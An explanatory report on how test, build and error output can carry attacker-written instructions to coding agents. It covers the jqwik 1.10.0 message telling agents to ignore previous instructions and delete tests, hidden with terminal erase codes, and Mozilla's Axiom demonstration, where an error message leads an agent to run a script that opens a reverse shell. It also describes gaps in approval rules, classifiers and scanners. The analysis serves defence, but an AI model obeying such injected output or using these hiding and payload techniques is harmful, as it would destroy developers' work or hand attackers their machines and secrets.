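# Test output, build logs and runtime errors as attacker-written input to coding agents

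## How program output reaches a coding agent, and who writes it

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a programming task. Software developers use coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to fix bugs, add features and check changes that other people send in. Much of the work is running the project's tests, build and linters (tools that inspect source code for errors and bad style). The agent uses what these programs print to choose its next step.

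Whoever wrote the code under test chooses much of its output. A stranger who contributes one test to an open-source project picks its name, the values it compares and the message it prints on failure. All of this can reach an agent that runs the test suite, so the stranger can use it to write to the agent. In 2026, version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a test library for Java, included an instruction to agents in its output.

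Program output here means everything that a test, build, linter or running application writes to standard output, standard error, a log or a report file. A process normally starts with two text streams: by convention, standard output carries results and standard error carries diagnostic messages. When the process ends, it also returns a numeric exit code, which is zero for success.

### From the command to the context window

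The model only produces text, so it cannot start a process itself. A program around it, called the harness, executes its tool calls, returns the results and enforces permissions. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides, adds the operating system as a third layer. For example, the model requests `pytest -q`, the harness checks the request against its policy, and the operating system runs the tests. The harness then adds the output, such as "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s", and exit code 1 to the model's context.

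Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex:

1. The harness builds a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model replies with a final message, which ends the loop, or with a tool call. A tool call names a tool and its arguments, for instance the shell tool and the command `npm test`.
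3. The harness runs the command and collects what it prints.
4. The harness appends that text to the prompt as a tool result and queries the model again with the longer prompt.

An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times for a single user request. Codex stores each tool call and its result as two items in a list, one with the command and one with the output as a plain string, linked by a shared identifier. Each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so a sentence that a test printed early in a session is still there many commands later unless the harness has compacted the conversation. Compaction replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute when it is close to exceeding the context window, the maximum number of tokens (fragments of text) that the model can handle in one call. The tool list can also include services beyond the shell, which the harness reaches through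 the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for calling external tools and receiving their results.

Anthropic's guide to building on Claude Code describes a session that begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model runs `npm test` in the shell, gets three failures back, edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. The development kit delivers the three failures as a "UserMessage", the same type it uses for anything the human sends while the loop is running. The underlying interface is similar. In Anthropic's documentation of the shell tool, a tool result appears inside a message with the role "user", with one field that identifies it as a tool result and another that flags an error. Neither field records who wrote the text. A sample function in the same documentation appends standard error to standard output and returns both as one string.

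Claude Code shortens long command output before the model sees it, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. If a successful command prints more than roughly 30,000 characters, the model gets a short preview and the path of a file it can search. If a failed command prints more than roughly 10,000, the model gets an excerpt from the beginning and the end, with no file to search. A test run that exits with code 1 counts as failed (Claude Code makes exceptions for `grep`, `diff` and a few similar commands), so the lower limit applies to failing tests. In a long log from a failing test, a contributor's text therefore reaches the model only if it is near the beginning or the end, and many test frameworks print their failures near the end.

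Other harnesses trim output differently. The template of mini-swe-agent, a small open-source agent, puts the exit code and the output in separate fields. As quoted in plmsmile's personal notes, it starts cutting at 10,000 characters and adds a warning telling the model to try a command that prints less. *VulnResolver* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs security flaws. Its tool shortens the log, puts a count of passed and failed assertions at the top, and keeps the full version outside the context window, where the agent can search it with its own script. These rules sort text by length, position and kind of result, but not by who wrote it.

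Some output reaches the model without a specific request from it. If the user has installed the right plugin, Claude Code reports type errors and warnings after every file edit. Anthropic also describes a monitoring tool that can watch a log file and pass each new line to the model as it appears. Even when the model requests output, the user may see little of it. In an example from UT Austin, one typed request to fix a bug and "run the relevant checks" starts six shell processes, four of which are test runs or static checkers.

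### Prompt injection by way of a test run

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, distinguish a direct form, in which a malicious user types the text, from an indirect form, in which the text sits in material that the application retrieves. Injection through program output is indirect, but unlike a poisoned web page, which exists before the agent opens it, poisoned test output may not exist until the agent runs the test.

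*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) treats the user's request, the system prompt that the developer configured and the user's private settings as trusted inputs to a coding agent in a developer's session. It treats everything that comes out of the repository or a command as untrusted, including standard output and standard error. In the paper's opening scenario, a contributor has tampered with a test fixture (supporting code or data that a test loads) so that it prints an official-looking request to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can then forge login tokens. A list of forbidden commands would not catch this attack, because the request involves no secret file and no suspicious command.

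Bouras and colleagues class this as a confused-deputy problem, in which a program is misled into using its authority on behalf of a party that lacks it. Here, a contributor who cannot write to the maintainer's files misleads an agent that can.

They also measured the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. When the attacker's instruction appeared in the output of pytest, the most common Python test framework, a team of agents under one shared permission policy carried it out in 4 of 15 runs. When the same instruction was in AGENTS.md, a file of standing guidance that the harness loads automatically, they carried it out in 11 of 15. The trials used one model, qwen3.5-flash, on five small repair tasks. The policy had already removed some permissions, so the counts reflect both how persuasive the text was and what the agents were still allowed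 to do. The results do suggest that an attacker can direct an agent through test output, though less effectively than through a file meant to guide it.

Defenders can use sandboxes and trust labels. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, network and credentials available to a running process. A trust label marks whether the source of a piece of text may instruct the agent. Labels depend on provenance, the record of which party or program produced the text, but the output of a single test run mixes text from several authors.

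### Where a contributor's text comes out

A contributor's code can set the text of program output in many places. These places differ in how much a maintainer can see in the diff, the list of changed lines they read before accepting a contribution.

| Channel | Where the text comes from | What the diff shows |
|---|---|---|
| Print statements and log calls | A literal string, or anything the code computes, reads from a file or downloads | The sentence if it is literal; otherwise only the code that produces it |
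| Assertion messages | Usually a literal beside the assertion, sometimes with run-time values in it | The literal part |
| Test names | A function name or string in the source; some frameworks build names from test data | The name, or the data if it stands in the repository |
| Exception text | A literal, or text that depends on the input, a library or a server's reply | The literal part only |
| Snapshot differences | The old side stands in a stored file; the new side is whatever the program now produces | The stored side |
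| Compiler warnings raised from source | A literal in a deprecation notice or warning directive; a macro can also generate it | The sentence, unless a macro builds it |
| Build scripts | The same freedom as a print statement, often before any test starts | The script, and the sentence if it is literal |
| Linter plugins | A message template in the plugin, often with names from the inspected code | The template if the plugin lives in the repository; a version number if it is a dependency |

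Attacker-written text is easiest for a reviewer to catch when it appears in the diff as a literal sentence, but even then it may get through. For example, a snapshot test compares the program's current output with a stored copy, which can run to thousands of lines that few people read closely. Text that the code assembles from fragments is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to work out what the program will print. If the code downloads the text, the diff contains only an address, and whoever controls that address can serve harmless text during the review and change it afterward. If the text arrives in a new release of a dependency, the diff may show only a changed version number.

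By default, pytest and Rust's built-in test runner show what a test prints only if the test fails, so a contributor who uses print statements to reach a coding agent has a reason to make the test fail. Compiler warnings and linter messages can appear without a failing test. Pytest also lets a configuration file in the repository add lines to the header and closing summary of its report, so a contributor who edits that file can insert text that looks like pytest's own.

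### One failing test, line by line

Suppose a small Rust project calculates invoices. A contributor opens a pull request that adds one test, `rounds_half_up`, which expects a total of 1050 cents, but the program returns 1049. A maintainer asks a coding agent to make the tests pass, and the agent runs `cargo test`. The output below is invented and shortened but follows the format of Rust's tools. The left-hand column names the author of each line. "Framework" covers the test runner and Rust's standard assertion code, and "project" means the existing maintainers.

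```
 1  compiler + project       warning: use of deprecated function `rates::parse`: call `rates::load` instead
 2  compiler                   --> src/invoice.rs:41:17
 3  framework                running 2 tests
 4  framework + project      test adds_line_items ... ok
 5  framework + contributor  test rounds_half_up ... FAILED
 6  framework + contributor  ---- rounds_half_up stdout ----
 7  project                  loaded 14 rates from tests/data/rates.json
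 8  framework + contributor  thread 'rounds_half_up' panicked at tests/totals.rs:27:5:
 9  framework + contributor  assertion `left == right` failed: <INJECTED SENTENCE WOULD STAND HERE>
10  framework + project        left: 1049
11  framework + contributor   right: 1050
12  framework                test result: FAILED. 1 passed; 1 failed; 0 ignored
```

The contributor writes parts of five of the twelve lines but no complete line. In line 9, Rust's assertion code writes everything up to the colon, and the contributor writes the rest as an optional argument to the assertion. That argument can contain line breaks, so the contributor can also add lines that imitate output from the compiler or test runner. The agent receives all of this as one string, with nothing to mark where one author's text ends and another's begins.

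Standard output and standard error do not help to separate them. Rust's test runner collects what a test writes to either stream and reprints it under a heading that ends in "stdout", as in line 6. The compiler's warning goes to standard error. A harness that joined the streams the way Anthropic's sample function does would put lines 1 and 2 after line 12.

The test may also be valid. If the project does round incorrectly, a reviewer has good reason to accept the test, and the agent has good reason to act on its failure. The same failure message can contain both an accurate bug report and an injected instruction.

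### Why the agent cannot skip this text

Without lines 8 to 11, the output shows only that something called `rounds_half_up` fails. The file, line number and two totals in those lines point the agent to the faulty calculation. In Anthropic's outline of how Claude Code might fix failing tests, it runs the suite, reads the error output, and then searches for the relevant source files. Zhang and colleagues' agent also relies on this kind of text. It uses compilation errors to fix its own edits, and assertion output and memory-error reports to refine its account of the flaw.

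There is some evidence that agents do better when their harness pushes them to use program output. UT Austin's slides describe an experiment in which LangChain, a company that makes agent software, kept the model fixed and reworked the harness. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. LangChain changed several things at once, but the slides attribute the largest share of the gain to a rule that the agent must run the verification instead of rereading its own code and declaring it correct. A developer who wants a capable agent will therefore want one that runs tests often and takes the results seriously.

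If a harness kept the numbers and deleted the free text, the agent would lose useful information in many failures, because programmers often use the message after the colon to explain which rule the code has broken. Deleting the text might work in this example, since 1049 against 1050 is a decent clue to a rounding error.

Deleting only the instructions would not work either, because legitimate output often contains them. Line 1 contains an instruction to call a different function, and the agent should usually follow it. Rust's compiler proposes specific edits, and Jest, a JavaScript test framework, suggests a rerun with an extra flag when a snapshot has changed. Programmers write error messages to tell the reader what to do next, and an injected sentence can take the same form.

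## jqwik 1.10.0: a test library that printed an instruction to agents

Injected instructions can come from a test library's maintainer as well as from an outsider who submits a test. On 25 May 2026 Johannes Link, who maintains jqwik, published version 1.10.0 with seven new lines of code. They made every test session print an instruction for coding agents to disregard their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. The same lines then printed control codes that erased it from the screen of anyone watching in a terminal.

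jqwik does property-based testing for Java and Kotlin. The programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, for instance that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once, and the library generates many inputs in search of one that breaks the rule. It is a fairly small project: Gizmodo's *Dev Says He’s Getting Threats After Leaving a Booby Trap* put it at 699 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. But it is a test engine, so whatever it prints becomes part of the output of `mvn test`, the test command of the Java build tool Maven, and reaches any agent that runs the tests.

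### Discovery and reply

Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, got the new version through Dependabot, a GitHub service that automatically proposes dependency updates. On 27 May, two days after the release, he found an unfamiliar sentence in his test output, between the test summary and the heading "Results". He traced it to the method `printMessageForCodingAgents` in the published JAR, the archive file used to distribute Java libraries. At 07:33 UTC he opened an issue on jqwik's GitHub page, and 19 minutes later he opened another with Anthropic's Claude Code project.

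Accounts differ on how Batllet found the instruction. According to *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), an analysis by the security company Snyk, he spotted it in his build logs. Gizmodo credits a chatbot that was helping him review his code. Batllet's report to Anthropic supports Gizmodo's account, because he wrote that Claude Code pointed out the instruction the first time it ran the tests.

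His issue for jqwik was conciliatory. He assumed the sentence was a deliberate test of how well agents resist injection, and he asked Link to confirm that. He suggested mentioning the message in the release notes, adding a setting to turn it off, or replacing the destructive instruction with a harmless one, and said he was not asking Link to remove the message. He also warned that people who don't use agents might see such a line in a build log and conclude that an attacker had compromised the package. His own team had feared that until they found the source.

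Link had not meant it as a probe. According to OSnews, the first outlet to report the story, he was open to discussion but first wanted to know whether he was talking to a person or a chatbot. Other users called the change illegal and childish. Link replied that they had convinced him, told them to go ahead and sue, and called the message his "openly communicated resistance". The issue closed at 12:52 UTC, a little over five hours after Batllet opened it. Batllet dropped jqwik from his project, and a co-maintainer of pgjdbc, the Java driver for the PostgreSQL database, said he would look elsewhere for property-based testing.

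Link had set out his reasons in a blog essay the previous November. According to TechSpot's summary, he believes the benefits of generative AI do not make up for its energy use, its electronic waste, the misinformation it spreads and its unresolved treatment of other people's intellectual property. He also thinks a software project is entitled to oppose the technology. After the story spread, he sent the press one short statement saying that he was getting threats from many sides and would not comment further before seeing a lawyer.

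### How the sentence vanished from the screen

The new method made two print calls. The first wrote the sentence, which was 68 bytes of ordinary text with no line break at the end. The second wrote the following five bytes twice.

| Byte (hexadecimal) | Character | Effect in a terminal |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | Escape | Marks the start of a command, so the next characters do not appear as text |
| 5B | `[` | Introduces a parameter and a command letter |
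| 32 | `2` | Sets the parameter to "the whole line" |
| 4B | `K` | Erases the line the cursor is on and leaves the cursor where it was |
| 0D | Carriage return | Moves the cursor back to the first column |

The second round makes no visible difference on a terminal that obeyed the first.

The missing line break is what makes the trick work. With no break after the sentence, the cursor was still on the same line when the erase command arrived. Maven's next piece of output, the tag `[INFO]`, then landed in the first column of the emptied line. Here are the two views side by side, with the sentence replaced by a placeholder and the control bytes spelled out:

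```
In a captured log:
  [INFO] Tests run: 1, Failures: 0, Errors: 0, Skipped: 0
  <SENTENCE TO AGENTS>ESC[2K CR ESC[2K CR[INFO]
  [INFO] Results:

On a terminal screen:
  [INFO] Tests run: 1, Failures: 0, Errors: 0, Skipped: 0
  [INFO]
  [INFO] Results:
```

Maven normally prints an empty `[INFO]` line at that point, so the screen looks the same as after any other test run.

Only a terminal emulator, the program that draws the text window, treats the five bytes as commands. Other programs treat them as data. A continuous integration (CI) server, which builds and tests every proposed change, saves them in its log along with the sentence. The test panel of an IDE, a programmer's editing environment, may display the sentence in full. A harness typically collects program output through a pipe, which passes bytes along unchanged, so the model receives the whole sentence, perhaps followed by a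 few stray characters. If the harness strips control codes from output, as some programs do, it keeps the sentence but removes the only sign that someone tried to hide it.

The line can stay hidden even from a person who checks the saved log later. If they print it in a terminal with `cat`, the terminal receives the same bytes and erases the line again. But the erase command clears only one row of the screen, so in a window narrower than 68 columns the sentence would wrap onto a second row and its beginning would stay visible.

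### The softened message in 1.10.1

Link released version 1.10.1 by 29 May. Its message no longer mentions deletion. It says that AI agents must not use the library and tells them to disregard previous instructions and ignore all results from jqwik test runs.

Link also stopped hiding the message by default. Crosley (2026) points out in *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker* that the new version's `jqwik.hideAntiAiClause` setting, which sounds like an off switch, only adds the erase codes after the message. This hides the message in the user's terminal, but the agent still receives it. Link adopted two of Batllet's three suggestions, less destructive wording and more documentation, but gave users no way to stop the message from printing.

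Snyk describes the new instruction as non-destructive. It doesn't destroy files, but an agent that obeyed it could disregard a test failure and might report a broken change as finished. The new wording is also harder for an agent to dismiss. No user is likely to want an agent to follow an order to delete tests, but a rule against using a library with AI resembles a licence condition, and a user might well want to know about it. The sensible response is to tell the user about the rule and keep reading the test results in the meantime.

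### What the release notes disclosed, and when

According to Snyk's timeline, the release notes did not mention the hidden behavior on 25 May, and Link added an admission after the backlash. The notes for 1.10.0 also contain a line under "Breaking Changes" that strongly discourages using jqwik 1.10 or later with coding agents. Link's supporters can cite that line as fair warning.

Batllet's two statements are the closest to the events, and they largely reconcile these accounts. When he opened the issue on the morning of 27 May, he wrote that he could find no mention of the behavior in the release notes, the README or the user guide. In his closing comment, which a reader quotes under the OSnews article, he wrote that Link had shipped the change with a line in the notes that documented the policy "but not the technical behaviour". Together, the statements suggest that Link announced at release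 that agents were unwelcome, and explained only after Batllet's complaint that the library would print an order to delete code and then erase that order from the screen. The closing comment suggests that the policy line was already in the notes on 25 May, but does not prove it.

Soon after that, and before the issue closed, the user guide gained a description of the mechanism. It presents the erasing as a courtesy to human readers, to spare them the distraction. Gizmodo found that by the afternoon of 29 May, the release notes told users they "should no longer use" version 1.10.0.

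A developer who read the policy line before deciding whether to install the update could expect an unsupported tool or perhaps a refusal to run, but nothing in the line suggested that the tests would print an instruction telling the developer's own agent to act against the project. Many users would not have seen the line, because jqwik can be installed as a dependency of another dependency.

### Why supply-chain checks had nothing to report

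Most automatic checks for malicious packages look for signs that someone has tampered with a release or that its code does something dangerous, and jqwik 1.10.0 showed neither.

Hash pinning compares the downloaded file with a recorded fingerprint to detect whether someone has swapped or altered it. It would not have flagged this JAR, which was the official one. Build provenance records who built a package, from what source and by what process, and SLSA, a widely used framework for supply-chain security, grades it by level. These records are meant to expose impostors. Here Link, the legitimate maintainer, had committed the change and released it through the project's normal build, so the record was correct and would have accurately identified Link as the author of the instruction.

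Malware scanners look for scripts that run at installation, network connections, writes to the file system and obfuscated strings. Version 1.10.0 made the same system calls (requests to the operating system) as the 1.9 series, because test engines routinely print to standard output. The added string was in plain English, so to flag it, a scanner would have needed to interpret its meaning and account for who might read it.

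Snyk notes that the case does not map cleanly onto the criteria for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, because Link added the instruction on purpose and the library had no accidental defect. The weakness is in agents that act on what they read. To find affected projects, Snyk advises searching dependency lists for version 1.10.0 and old logs for the instruction. The log search helps only once the instruction's wording is public.

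A human reviewer could easily have caught the instruction, because Link didn't disguise the source code and the method's name revealed its purpose. But few teams read the source of a minor update to a library they use only in tests. Link hid only the printed output. Malicious packages more often hide their code from reviewers, for instance by compressing it or by activating it only on a build server.

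Crosley recommends a filter that flags erase codes in captured output, which would have caught version 1.10.0. It would also flag harmless programs, since progress bars and spinners use the same codes to redraw a line. It would miss text hidden by other means, such as invisible Unicode characters, padding that pushes the text off the right edge of the window, or text in the background color. By default it would also miss version 1.10.1, which prints its instruction openly, without erase codes.

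### What agents did

The only first-hand account of an agent's reaction is Batllet's report to Anthropic. He was using Claude Code with Opus 4.7. By his account, the agent noticed the instruction on the first test run, told him about it before doing anything else, and did not follow it. It then unpacked the JAR, searched his local store of Maven packages and found the method that printed the text. Finally, it saved a note in the project's memory file so that later sessions would recognize the pattern.

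Crosley observes that no file permission or sandbox had to block the agent, because it never tried to delete anything. The model's own judgment was the first barrier and was enough in this case, so the session did not test any limits on what the agent could do after reading the output.

One session reported by one user is weak evidence about coding agents in general, and this was an easy case. The printed instruction opened with the stock phrase of prompt injection and called for a plainly destructive action unrelated to the task. The session doesn't show what Claude Code would have done with a less obvious request, such as the official-looking key change that Bouras and colleagues describe.

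Some later reports claim that agents obeyed the instruction. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* says so in its headline and describes version 1.10.1 as the release that "stops deleting tests". Herm-an's Workshop (2026), a blog, states that Link's trap "worked". Gizmodo makes a different error, saying that the app itself deletes any project in which it detects an agent. jqwik did not detect agents and printed the same text for everyone. It had no code to delete a project, so any deletion would have had to come from an agent that followed the instruction.

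Someone also claimed, in the title of an issue on jqwik's own page, that embedded malware had destroyed months of work. At least one developer called the issue a fake but offered no proof. No session log, commit or damaged repository appears to have surfaced to support any of these claims. Snyk had a commercial incentive to play up the danger, but it answered "Mostly no" to its own question of whether the injection worked.

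The record contains one refusal and no confirmed deletions, which is too little to estimate an attack success rate or to conclude that every agent refused. Version 1.10.0 was the newest release for at most four days, and relatively few projects use jqwik, so few agents may have seen the instruction. A developer whose agent deleted tests could also have quickly restored them from version control and never mentioned it.

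### Resistance or sabotage

Link's defenders see the message as a fair way to enforce his stated wish. OSnews argues that people who let an AI tool pull in code they have not read have only themselves to blame, and finds the instruction relatively mild. Several of its readers agree, arguing that Link told people not to use jqwik with agents and that the instruction reached only those who did so anyway. They add that it told agents only to remove his own work, and that people running the tests by hand lost nothing.

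The claim about his own work is the weakest part of this defense. In property-based testing the library's users write the tests, so an order to delete all jqwik tests covers files that Link did not write and does not own. HD Moore, the head of the security company runZero and a well-known figure in open source, made this objection in remarks that TechSpot quotes. He acknowledged that developers had shipped destructive code for political reasons before, but said that this case "just seems mean", because Link had hidden the message from the terminal and because it reached users' tests. (Moore spoke as though the tests had really been deleted, which nobody has shown.)

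Batllet accepted that Link could refuse to support coding agents, but he objected to harming their users. He argued that an agent has no interests of its own, so the loss would fall on the person whose files it deleted, and that person got no warning and no way to opt out. Link's message would do the most harm to users of the least careful agents, who may also be the least likely to have read his release notes.

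Link's critics also point to jqwik's licence, the Eclipse Public License 2.0, which does not forbid using the library with AI tools. Readers at OSnews pointed out that Link could have chosen different terms or refused to help people who use agents. Others replied that language models already violate the same licence when they reproduce code without its notices. But that complaint is about the companies that train models, and a developer whose agent runs a jqwik test has not necessarily copied anything.

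Link's views were public, his code was readable and his notes carried a warning, but he hid the message itself from the people using agents. It was meant to discourage them from using agents, and would have worked better if they could see it. Hiding it made sense as a courtesy only if they didn't need to know about it, but they did, because their files were at stake. Version 1.10.1, which shows its message in plain sight, fits the phrase "openly communicated" much better than the version Link was defending when he used it.

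When earlier protests by maintainers caused damage, it did not depend on anyone reading a message and acting on it. In 2016 the maintainer of left-pad, a tiny JavaScript package, withdrew it from the public registry and broke the builds that relied on it. The maintainer of chef-sugar withdrew his package in 2019. In January 2022 the maintainer of colors and faker sabotaged both packages, adding an infinite loop to colors. Two months later node-ipc began overwriting files on machines with Russian or Belarusian IP addresses. That spring the maintainers of es5-ext, event-source-polyfill and styled-components only had their packages display messages against the war in Ukraine.

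jqwik is closest to those anti-war messages, since it only produced text. But the maintainers in 2022 wanted people to read their banners, while Link addressed a program and kept people from seeing what he had written. Whether his text did any harm depended on software he had not written and could not inspect. With node-ipc, an investigator could read the code and establish what it would do to a given machine. The jqwik code establishes only what the library would print, and the same release could be harmless on one developer's computer and destructive on another's, depending on the agent each of them used.

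This makes it hard to say what a package registry should do about such a release. Crosley wrote on 29 May that neither Maven Central, the public repository that distributed jqwik, nor GitHub had announced a position on prompt injection by a package's own maintainer. A few days later, Snyk still listed this as an open question, along with whether an agent's vendor is liable when the agent obeys. Snyk calls the episode protestware and "not a real attack", but warns that an attacker would hide instructions in the same way. An attacker would, however, have little reason to use a method name as revealing as `printMessageForCodingAgents`.

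## Mozilla's demonstration: a package whose error message names the next command

On 25 June 2026, a month after the release of jqwik 1.10.0, Mozilla's 0DIN (Zero Day Investigative Network) team published an attack on Claude Code that relies on ordinary technical advice. The team runs a bug bounty program for generative AI. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe a developer asking Claude Code to get a freshly downloaded project running. The agent hits an error and runs the command recommended in the error message, which gives an attacker control of the developer's account.

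### From setup notes to a remote shell

The attacker needs a public GitHub repository and a domain name. The repository holds a small Python package called Axiom, which presents itself as a deployment platform. The attack then runs in five stages:

1. The setup notes tell the reader to install some dependencies and then run an initialization command once, before anything else.
2. The agent installs the dependencies and tries to use the package. The package looks for a file that shows it has been set up, doesn't find one, and stops with an error. The error names the initialization command as the fix.
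3. The agent runs that command, which starts a shell script from the repository.
4. The script looks up a TXT record at the attacker's domain and executes whatever text comes back. TXT records are free-text entries in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses.
5. The text is an encoded command that opens a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's server through which the attacker can type commands.

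The terminal shows only two messages, that Axiom is initializing and that the environment is ready. If the agent receives the same two messages as its tool result, it has no reason to think the repair went wrong. Meanwhile, the attacker can read every key and password in the developer's environment variables and install a backdoor before closing the connection. The attacker can change the payload by editing the DNS record, which leaves no trace in the repository's history.

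Hall and Engelbrecht describe a single run. They don't report the number of attempts, the model version or the permission setting, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it does. They also report no tests of other agents, although Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* concludes that almost every agent is susceptible. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) cites a separate study in which prompt injections got GitHub Copilot and Cursor to execute malicious commands up to 84% of the time. That study used different payloads and products, so its figure can't be used to estimate how often Hall and Engelbrecht's attack succeeds.

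The write-up does not mention any contact with Anthropic, and the news coverage carries no reply from the company.

### Advice instead of an order

Axiom's error reports a real condition, that the package has not been initialized, and recommends the same step as the setup notes. Unlike jqwik's message, it contains no order to disregard or destroy anything. Many legitimate packages fail in the same way until someone configures them, and programmers normally do what such errors suggest. Both the notes and the error are in plain view, although SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes prompts "hidden" in the repository.

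A detector that looks for instruction-like language therefore has little to detect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such detector, a probe that scans program output before the model reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. Anthropic's example is a web page that tells the agent to ignore previous instructions and run a downloaded script. A probe strict enough to flag Axiom's error would also flag many harmless ones, and the agent would see warnings on most of its failed commands.

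The demonstration does not reveal how much the error itself contributed. The setup notes had already named the same command, so the agent might have run it without ever seeing a failure. Hall and Engelbrecht could have separated the two by removing the command from the notes in one run and from the error in another, but they report no such comparison. (The VATS experiment does compare instructions in errors with instructions in successful results.)

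### What reviewers, scanners and the agent could see

Hall and Engelbrecht say that the repository contains no malicious code and that every file in it would pass review. The first claim is true of the reverse shell, which exists only in the DNS record. But the repository's script contains the line that fetches text from the attacker's domain and executes it. A reviewer who read that line could not know what the record contained, but would have good reason to ask why the script runs a configuration value as a command. The line is not hard to find, because the script is only a few lines long.

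The bigger problem is that nobody may check the code. A maintainer reads a contributor's changes before merging them, but a developer who downloads an unfamiliar project and asks an agent to start it usually hasn't reviewed any of it.

Static scanners, which inspect code without running it, could not have found the reverse shell either. According to Hall and Engelbrecht, such a scanner would see only a DNS lookup. A scanner that searches for known malware would probably pass the repository, but one with a rule against executing downloaded text might flag the script. Hall and Engelbrecht do not name a scanner or report running one, but TechRadar's *'Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this'* presents their prediction as a finding and states that antivirus and firewall software did not detect the attack.

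Mozilla's account of network monitoring covers only the DNS lookup, which would look routine. The reverse shell then opens a second connection, to the attacker's server. Tom's Hardware points out that a company with tightly controlled network access could detect that connection, though most developers don't work under such controls.

The agent was in the best position to investigate. It could have opened the script before running it, and could safely have looked up the DNS record. Hall and Engelbrecht write that Claude Code read the project's files, but they don't say whether these included the script. The agent either saw the line that executes the fetched text and ran the script anyway, or ran a stranger's program without reading it. A full log of the session would show which of these two failures occurred.

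### The limits of approving a literal command

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user has to approve most shell commands. The example approval prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description, "Run the test suite", above the literal command, `npm test`. For Axiom, the prompt would presumably show a phrase about initialization above the initialization command. Both lines would be accurate, but the user couldn't tell from them that the command starts a script that contacts a stranger's domain and executes the reply.

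Standing permissions have the same limitation. A user can let Claude Code run certain commands without asking, and Anthropic's documentation explains that these rules match the text of the command. In 2025 Anthropic fixed a flaw, described in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, that let a hijacked agent leak secrets through DNS requests without the user's approval. A stricter rule for DNS commands helps when the agent runs the lookup directly, but it never applies in 0DIN's attack because the lookup happens inside a script.

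Axiom's initialization command is a Python command, so many users would not have seen an approval prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 43% of active command-line users in June 2026 had a rule that approves anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Users who do get prompts approve 97% of them.

Anthropic also tested how well people read these prompts. In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing manual approval, and the testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at stake. Still, their task was easier than spotting 0DIN's attack, because the danger was visible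 in the prompt, while Axiom's command looks harmless even to someone who reads it carefully.

The replacement is auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and since 14 August 2026 new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in this mode. But the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because Anthropic removes file contents and program output so that hostile text cannot influence the decision. With Axiom, the classifier would receive only a request to get the project running and a command that fits it.

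Its default rules may or may not stop this attack. One forbids downloading and executing code, but here that step is hidden in the script. Another, as Anthropic originally described it, covers running code cloned from external repositories and could have stopped the attack. But Anthropic's current documentation says that the classifier trusts the working directory, and Axiom becomes the working directory when a developer downloads it and starts Claude Code inside it. No test of auto mode against this repository seems to be public, but AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that plausible documentation, with no overt order, led both Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in its equivalent to run a malicious program.

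### Prompt injection or an ordinary trojan

Hall and Engelbrecht call the attack indirect prompt injection. The label fits badly, because nothing diverted the agent from the developer's task of getting Axiom running. The harm came from what the program did, and a developer who followed the same error message by hand would have been compromised in the same way.

People do fall for such projects. The security company Elastic describes a campaign, which it links to North Korea, in which attackers send developers malicious coding exercises as part of fake job interviews. The victims run the code, and some have republished it on GitHub without realizing it was harmful.

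The attacker did not strictly need the error message, either. The package's own code raises the error, and that code was already running with the developer's privileges, so it could have fetched and executed the DNS record itself. Leaving that step to the agent has some advantages for the attacker, because the first file to run is harmless and the dangerous step looks like part of a documented setup. A recommended fix matters much more when its author cannot yet run code on the machine and needs the agent to do it.

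The label is still defensible, because the attacker wrote the text to make its reader run a particular command, and the agent ran it. "Confused deputy" is more exact, since the agent used the developer's authority on the attacker's behalf. The choice of term affects the defense, because a model that followed only its user's instructions could still have run this command as part of the project setup the user had requested. To refuse, it would have needed to distrust the program.

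Using an agent does make the attack more likely to succeed. A person setting up a project by hand can open the script, look up the project's owner or give up at each step. With an agent, the developer makes one decision and the agent makes the rest in quick succession. The agent's loop returns every failure to the model as something to fix, and it doesn't require a pause when the fix comes from a stranger. The developer may not even know that an error occurred.

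On the other hand, an agent can read a short script in seconds, which a person in a hurry often won't do, and Claude Code did unpack the jqwik archive to find the source of a suspicious line. Hall and Engelbrecht did not compare agents with people, so it is unclear which would fall for Axiom more often. Malicious repositories that could fool either are common. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* reports that the security firm Island found about 7,600 in one campaign, more than 1,400 of which posed as AI tools, agents or MCP servers.

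### Showing what a command will run

0DIN recommends that agents show what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything that script fetches. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* summarizes this as judging what a command will execute at run time instead of its literal text. For Axiom, showing the script's contents would be easy to implement and useful. The harness could follow the initialization command to the script and print the script in the approval prompt, where the user could see the line that executes downloaded text.

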